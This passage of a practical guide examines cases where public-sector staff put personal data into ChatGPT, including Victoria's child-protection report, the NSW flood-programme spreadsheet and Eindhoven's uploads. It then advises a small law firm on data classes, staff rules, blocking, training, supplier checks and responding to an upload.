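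OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* examined a report that described how a father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes, but later counted the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' strengths. The investigation treats the later passage as the clearest sign that a chatbot wrote part of the report, because no trained practitioner could reasonably have written it.

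A team manager signed off the report and the department filed it. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a departmental lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report, filed a new one, and told the people affected. Between them, the mother, the father and the child's carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

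The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC didn't accept the denial. Colleagues said the worker had typed in client names when showing them how to use the tool, and the suspect passages were full of names. OVIC also doubted that someone in a hurry would take out every name and put it back afterwards, especially someone who had overlooked the doll. It could find only on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered personal information, because the department's logs recorded visits to ChatGPT but not what anyone typed.

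The worker's team had known about the habit for three or four months, possibly longer. When the department reviewed 796 cases that the same work unit had handled over a year, it found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including American spelling and gushing phrases such as "unwavering dedication". The count is rough because reviewers sometimes disagreed and often couldn't tell a chatbot's prose from the unit's generally poor work. OVIC read nine of the documents and thought that staff had probably entered personal information into ChatGPT for these too, though none was as dangerous as the court report.

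The department then checked its logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website on a work device. Some of them may only have been curious, and the logs did not include anyone who used a phone. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed all of these employees to ask what they had used ChatGPT for, and ten replied.

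### Why Victoria's policies were not enough

The department told OVIC that it already had suitable controls, including an acceptable-use policy, online courses on privacy and security, and a code of conduct. OVIC replied that staff couldn't learn from these whether or how they were allowed to use a new kind of tool. In May 2023, the department had held three sessions that covered the risks of generative AI, but only for managers and leaders, and it relied on them to pass the message on. It had no rule about chatbots and hadn't blocked any, although it could block websites.

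The department told all staff in October 2023 not to enter client or case information into chatbots. It issued this guidance after the worker had written the report but before it notified OVIC. OVIC thought the content was broadly sound. But the department also told staff to do their own risk assessment, which weakened the prohibitions, and it included no real examples. Two lunchtime sessions, attended by 550 and 500 people, dealt mostly with how criminals use AI.

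By the time OVIC finished its investigation, the department still couldn't see what staff were typing. OVIC concluded that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". In September 2024 it ordered the department to take six actions:

1. Tell child protection staff, by 24 September 2024, not to use outside AI text tools for their work.
2. Block 15 named tools for those staff, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026.
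3. Search regularly for new tools of the same kind, so that it could block those as well.
4. Stop the same staff using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant.
5. Notify OVIC as it completed each of these steps.
6. Report to OVIC on how well they were working, in March and September of 2025 and 2026.

The ban on Copilot goes further than confidentiality requires. A business account might have kept the family's details away from OpenAI, but the chatbot could just as easily have described the doll as a strength. OVIC was enforcing duties of both accuracy and security, so a firm worried only about confidentiality need not copy the fourth action. The order also left the department's other staff free to use chatbots, and it didn't cover AI features built into ordinary search engines.

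The department accepted that it had broken both duties but called the case isolated, which is hard to reconcile with 100 suspect files in one unit. OVIC's investigation can't show whether the blocks worked, because it ended before they began. Any evidence of that would be in the four later reports, the last of which was due in September 2026. As written, the order stopped requiring the blocks on 5 November 2026.

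### The spreadsheet in New South Wales

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet came from a programme for households in the flood-hit Northern Rivers region and had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows. According to the Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it contained personal information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. It held no passport, driving licence or bank details.

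The authority told the public in October 2025, nearly seven months after the upload. Some delay was unavoidable because forensic analysts had to work out who was in the spreadsheet, but flood victims could do nothing to guard against misuse until they received a letter. The authority also commissioned an independent review, which looked in part at how it had identified and managed the breach.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority thinks the risk of misuse is low. It has found no evidence that anyone outside has obtained the data or put it online, and government specialists are still monitoring the internet and criminal marketplaces. They can find a stolen copy for sale this way, but they can't establish whether a contractor at OpenAI read the spreadsheet or whether OpenAI still has it.

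The review called for better governance, training and security. The authority has since added guidance on AI to its privacy plan, tightened access to its systems and introduced controls to stop staff uploading personal information to AI tools. It has also limited manual downloads from core systems such as its grants management software. This may be the most useful change, because an employee needs to have 12,000 rows in a file before uploading them all at once. A download limit also helps protect against misdirected emails and lost laptops. It protects the data even from someone who has never read the policy, which matters with temporary staff, who may start work months before the next training session.

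### Eindhoven's check on outgoing traffic

In autumn 2025, the city of Eindhoven examined a sample of the data leaving its network and found that staff were uploading personal data to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. Most of it came from departments that provide care and support to residents. Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* cites reports by the broadcasters Omroep Brabant and NOS that the uploads included youth care documents, internal reports and CVs.

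On 23 October 2025, the city reported the breach to the Dutch data protection authority and banned staff from using public AI websites. It directed them to Copilot, running inside the municipality's secured environment, according to Lintermans in *Privacy and LLMs*.

At first the city said it couldn't establish how much staff had uploaded. In June 2026 NOS reported that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. OpenAI had yet to confirm that it had acted on the city's deletion request. A solicitors' firm that wants one letter deleted is unlikely to get a faster answer.

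Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the Eindhoven uploads to ignorance and convenience. Both explanations are plausible, but they call for different remedies. Training can help people who don't know that a chatbot sends text to another company, while those who know but are in a hurry need a tool that is as quick as the chatbot.

### Whether bans fail and approved tools work

The claim that bans lead staff to hide their AI use is less well supported than it sounds, though many consultants and lawyers make it and add that a good approved tool makes that use visible again. Victoria had no rule on chatbots when the worker used one, so the case shows that general policies failed but is little evidence about bans. Eindhoven imposed its ban after the uploads. In New South Wales, the authority had not approved ChatGPT, but it describes issuing clear guidance on such tools only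 in response to the breach.

Better evidence that staff ignore bans comes from the Netherlands. Pinsent Masons note that the data protection authority there saw an increase in breach reports involving workplace chatbots. In at least one case, at a general practice, the employee had broken an explicit rule. But the regulator hears about a ban only when someone breaks it, so its reports don't show how often staff comply.

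The evidence for approved tools is no better. Eindhoven introduced its block and its internal tool together, so if uploads later fell, it would be unclear which had caused it. The Victorian order provided no approved tool. The main support for approved tools is the motive that staff describe. The child protection worker wanted to save time and write more professionally, and a tool that does both removes most of the reason to use a consumer chatbot.

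An organisation with several offices could test fairly cheaply whether providing an approved tool reduces the use of consumer chatbots. It could give one office the tool in January and another in April, then compare the two offices' visits to consumer chatbots between January and March. It would also need an anonymous survey, because staff who switched to their phones would not appear in the logs and could be mistaken for staff who had stopped using consumer chatbots.

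Until there is good evidence about which controls work, a firm has to rely on what seems plausible. Blocking the website makes a free chatbot slower to reach, and an approved tool gives staff a quicker alternative, so it is reasonable to do both rather than use a written ban alone, which has neither effect.

### Tasks, data and an approved tool

If the family's solicitor works in a firm of 20 people with no AI policy, the firm should start by finding out what staff use chatbots for, or would like to. The Victorian email was a poor way to ask because it came from the head of IT, went only to people whose visits the department had logged, and reminded them of the policies they might have broken. An anonymous form, with a promise that nobody will be disciplined for what it reveals, should work better. Answers at this firm would probably include shortening letters, summarising expert reports,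 building chronologies and softening the tone of emails.

Next, the firm should sort its documents into a few classes that a busy person can remember. Four are probably enough.

| Class | Examples | Consumer chatbot | Approved business tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or invented | A question about court procedure, a spreadsheet formula tested on made-up figures | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | A staff rota, a draft marketing plan | No, unless the firm has cleared it for release | Yes |
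| Client data | Letters, emails, attendance notes, accounts | No, even without names | Yes, for tasks on the firm's list |
| Restricted | Safeguarding reports, papers under a court's confidentiality order | No | Only if a named partner agrees |

In the third row, a letter without names counts as client data because the remaining facts may still identify the family. Some documents in that class would be harmless once edited, but the solicitor would have to judge each one, and busy people do that badly.

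The firm can then choose an approved tool that handles the tasks on its list and whose terms protect the text. Firms tend to underestimate how much speed matters. If the approved tool needs a separate login and takes a minute to open, solicitors will be tempted to use the free one. Everyone who handles client data should have an account on their first day, including temps, trainees and holiday cover for the phones.

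### A one-page rule

Westhoeve, an employment lawyer, advises employers to name the tools staff may and may not use, give examples of acceptable use, list the internal alternatives, say whom to ask, and state the consequences of breaking the rules. The law firm CMS says an employer's policy should also cover legal privilege and list the tools approved for legal matters. CMS would apply these rules to the whole organisation, because a sales manager can paste a lawyer's advice into a chatbot as easily as the legal department can.

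For the solicitor's firm, the rule could read:

- Use the firm's AI tool for client work. You can open it from the toolbar.
- Never put client data into any other AI tool, on any device, including your own phone. Taking out the names does not make it safe.
- You may use a public chatbot for general questions that contain no client facts. "How does a court decide where a child should live?" is fine. "Shorten this letter to Mrs Patel" is not.
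- Do not connect any AI tool to your work email or files unless IT has set it up.
- Read everything the tool writes before you use it. You are responsible for it.
- If you are unsure, ask the practice manager first.
- If you have already pasted something in, tell the practice manager today and don't delete anything yet. We will not discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly. We may if they hide one.

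Under the penultimate sentence, the firm gives up a sanction it might want. But a firm can rarely discover an upload to a personal account at home unless the person who made it reports it, and Westhoeve warns that staff who fear punishment for every mistake may hide their errors. Staff should also know that the firm will treat repeated or deliberate breaches differently.

For cases that no rule covers, Illingworth suggests asking yourself whether you would want what you're about to do to come up in an internal audit with your name on it. The question is useful to someone unsure about pasting in client data, but it won't help someone who sees nothing wrong with it.

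### Blocking and monitoring

The simplest way to block a chatbot is to stop the office network from looking up the numerical address that matches the website's name. When a solicitor types the name, the page doesn't load. The network can also block connections to particular numerical addresses. Victoria had to use one or both of these methods.

Neither method affects a phone on a mobile network or a computer at home. New services also appear constantly, which is why OVIC made the department search for them. If a provider runs its free and business versions at the same web address, blocking the free version may also block the one the firm has bought. Some business products let an administrator allow only the firm's own accounts.

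To see what staff send to a chatbot, a firm has to read traffic that the browser has encrypted. Its security software can sit between the browser and the website, decrypt each message, check it and encrypt it again. The software usually checks for patterns such as account numbers or client references, and it can warn the user or stop the upload. It detects structured data, such as a spreadsheet of dates of birth, more reliably than personal details described in prose, such as two paragraphs about a firefighter whose child has epilepsy.

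Sampling is a cheaper way to find out whether there is a problem. Suppose staff make 40 uploads of client data in a month, and the IT manager checks one upload in 20 at random. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average the manager will see only two of the 40, so sampling can show that staff are uploading client data without showing how often. Eindhoven similarly knew it had a leak well before anyone could measure it.

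Monitoring also intrudes on staff. Software that decrypts all web traffic will show the IT manager a colleague's online banking and medical appointments. The firm can limit decryption to AI websites, tell staff beforehand, start with totals for the whole office, and look at an individual's use only for a specific reason. Where employees have a works council, Westhoeve suggests involving it in the policy. After the court report, the Victorian department began sending automatic reminders of its rules to staff who visited AI sites. An on-screen reminder and a block on the best-known free chatbots may be enough for a firm of 20, though a child protection service has a stronger case for more monitoring.

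### Training with real cases

Victoria's lunchtime sessions reached hundreds of people and mostly warned them about hackers. A better session for the solicitor's firm would take half an hour and start with the doll, which few people forget. Staff could then read a fictional client letter, mark every fact that might identify the family, and write a prompt that gets the same help without including those facts. Most people will miss something, and they will learn more from finding out what they missed than from a slide about being careful.

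The trainer should avoid overstating the danger. Westhoeve warns that a chatbot might show fragments of one person's text to another user who asks a similar question, and many training courses lead with this risk. This is very unlikely for a letter pasted in once, and a sceptical accountant who learns that may dismiss the rest of the training. The sounder reasons for keeping client data out are that the provider keeps a readable copy, people may review it, a thief may get into the account, and the client never agreed to any of it.

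Managers need separate training on what to do when they notice signs that staff are using chatbots. In Victoria, a whole team knew for months that the worker was using ChatGPT, and the manager signed the court report without correcting the passage about the doll.

### What to tell clients

A firm should state in its engagement letter which kind of AI tool it uses, what it uses the tool for, and whether the provider can keep or read the text entered into it. Two or three sentences are enough for ordinary work with an approved tool. A solicitor who needs to use a tool outside those terms should give the client a specific explanation and the chance to refuse.

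The firm should also warn clients about using chatbots themselves. A parent who receives a frightening letter about custody may well paste it into a free chatbot account and ask what it means, and at least one US judge has held that a client waived privilege by sharing a lawyer's advice that way. The firm could put a warning at the top of the letter: "Please don't put this letter into a public AI chatbot. If anything in it is unclear, call us." The firm then has to answer those calls, because a client who can't get through will use the chatbot.

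### Checking suppliers

Client data can also reach an AI company through software that the firm bought for another purpose. In Zscaler's figures, the writing assistant Grammarly accounted for 38% of the data sent to AI tools, compared with 21% for ChatGPT. A grammar checker may process every word of a letter that its writer would never paste into a chatbot. Palmer quotes Zscaler's view that the riskiest tools "tend to be those that employees use without thinking", and the company recommends listing every product with AI features and switching off any features that came on automatically. Zscaler sells tools for doing this, but the advice is sound and a small firm can follow it with a spreadsheet.

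The list of products needs an owner and a date for the next check, because suppliers add features in routine updates. For each product, the owner should record who receives the text, whether anyone trains models on it, how long they keep it, and who at the supplier will answer questions after a breach.

Dutch cities have reached different conclusions about Microsoft Copilot. In February 2025 Amsterdam stopped a trial of it after a privacy assessment for the Dutch central government found that organisations could not yet use it in compliance with the rules. *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025), published by the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), advised members to decide deliberately whether the risks outweighed the benefits. Eight months later Eindhoven was sending its staff to Copilot as the safe alternative to ChatGPT. Both cities may have been right,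 because Amsterdam was comparing Copilot with the law's requirements and Eindhoven was comparing it with what its staff were already doing.

### The first day after an upload

Suppose the firm's IT manager finds the family's letter in the solicitor's personal ChatGPT history at nine on Monday morning. The instinct is to delete the chat at once. That would destroy the only precise record of what went to OpenAI, so the firm should work in this order:

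1. **Note the time.** The deadline for notifying the regulator is probably already running. One person, not the solicitor, should take charge and keep a log.
2. **Close anything still open.** If the solicitor has shared the chat by link, withdraw the link. Disconnect any mailbox or file store from the account, sign out other devices, and change the password. Write down each setting before changing it.
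3. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the whole conversation, including the original letter, any attachments and every redraft. Record the dates, the type of account, whether training and memory were on, and which browser extensions the solicitor had installed. The saved copy contains the child's diagnosis, so only the people handling the incident should be able to open it.
4. **Look for other letters.** Search the history for other clients before deleting anything. This takes minutes and gives a far better answer than the Victorian reviewers could get from prose style.
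5. **Delete.** First check that no court case or complaint obliges the firm or the solicitor to keep the original chat. Then remove the chat, any uploaded file and anything the memory feature saved from it, and turn off training.
6. **Write to the provider.** Ask OpenAI to confirm the deletion and to say whether it selected the chat for training or human review. The solicitor may have to send the request, as the account holder. Identify the chat by its date and time, without repeating the family's details.
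7. **Assess whom to notify.** Consider the data protection regulator, the solicitor's professional regulator, the firm's insurer and the people in the letter. With a child's diagnosis involved, reporting is the safer choice. Record the reasons whichever way the decision goes.
8. **Tell the client.** Say what the letter contained, where it went, what the firm has done and what it doesn't yet know. The other parent's data is in the letter too, and any notice to that parent needs care so that it doesn't reveal the advice.

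A sole practitioner has nobody else to take charge and should ring a colleague or the insurer's helpline before touching the account.

The 72 hours run out on Thursday morning, and the firm may not have OpenAI's answer by then. It can send the regulator a first report with what it knows and add the rest later. If Eindhoven is any guide, confirmation of deletion may take many months, so the firm should tell the family that it has asked for confirmation but not promise that the letter has been deleted.
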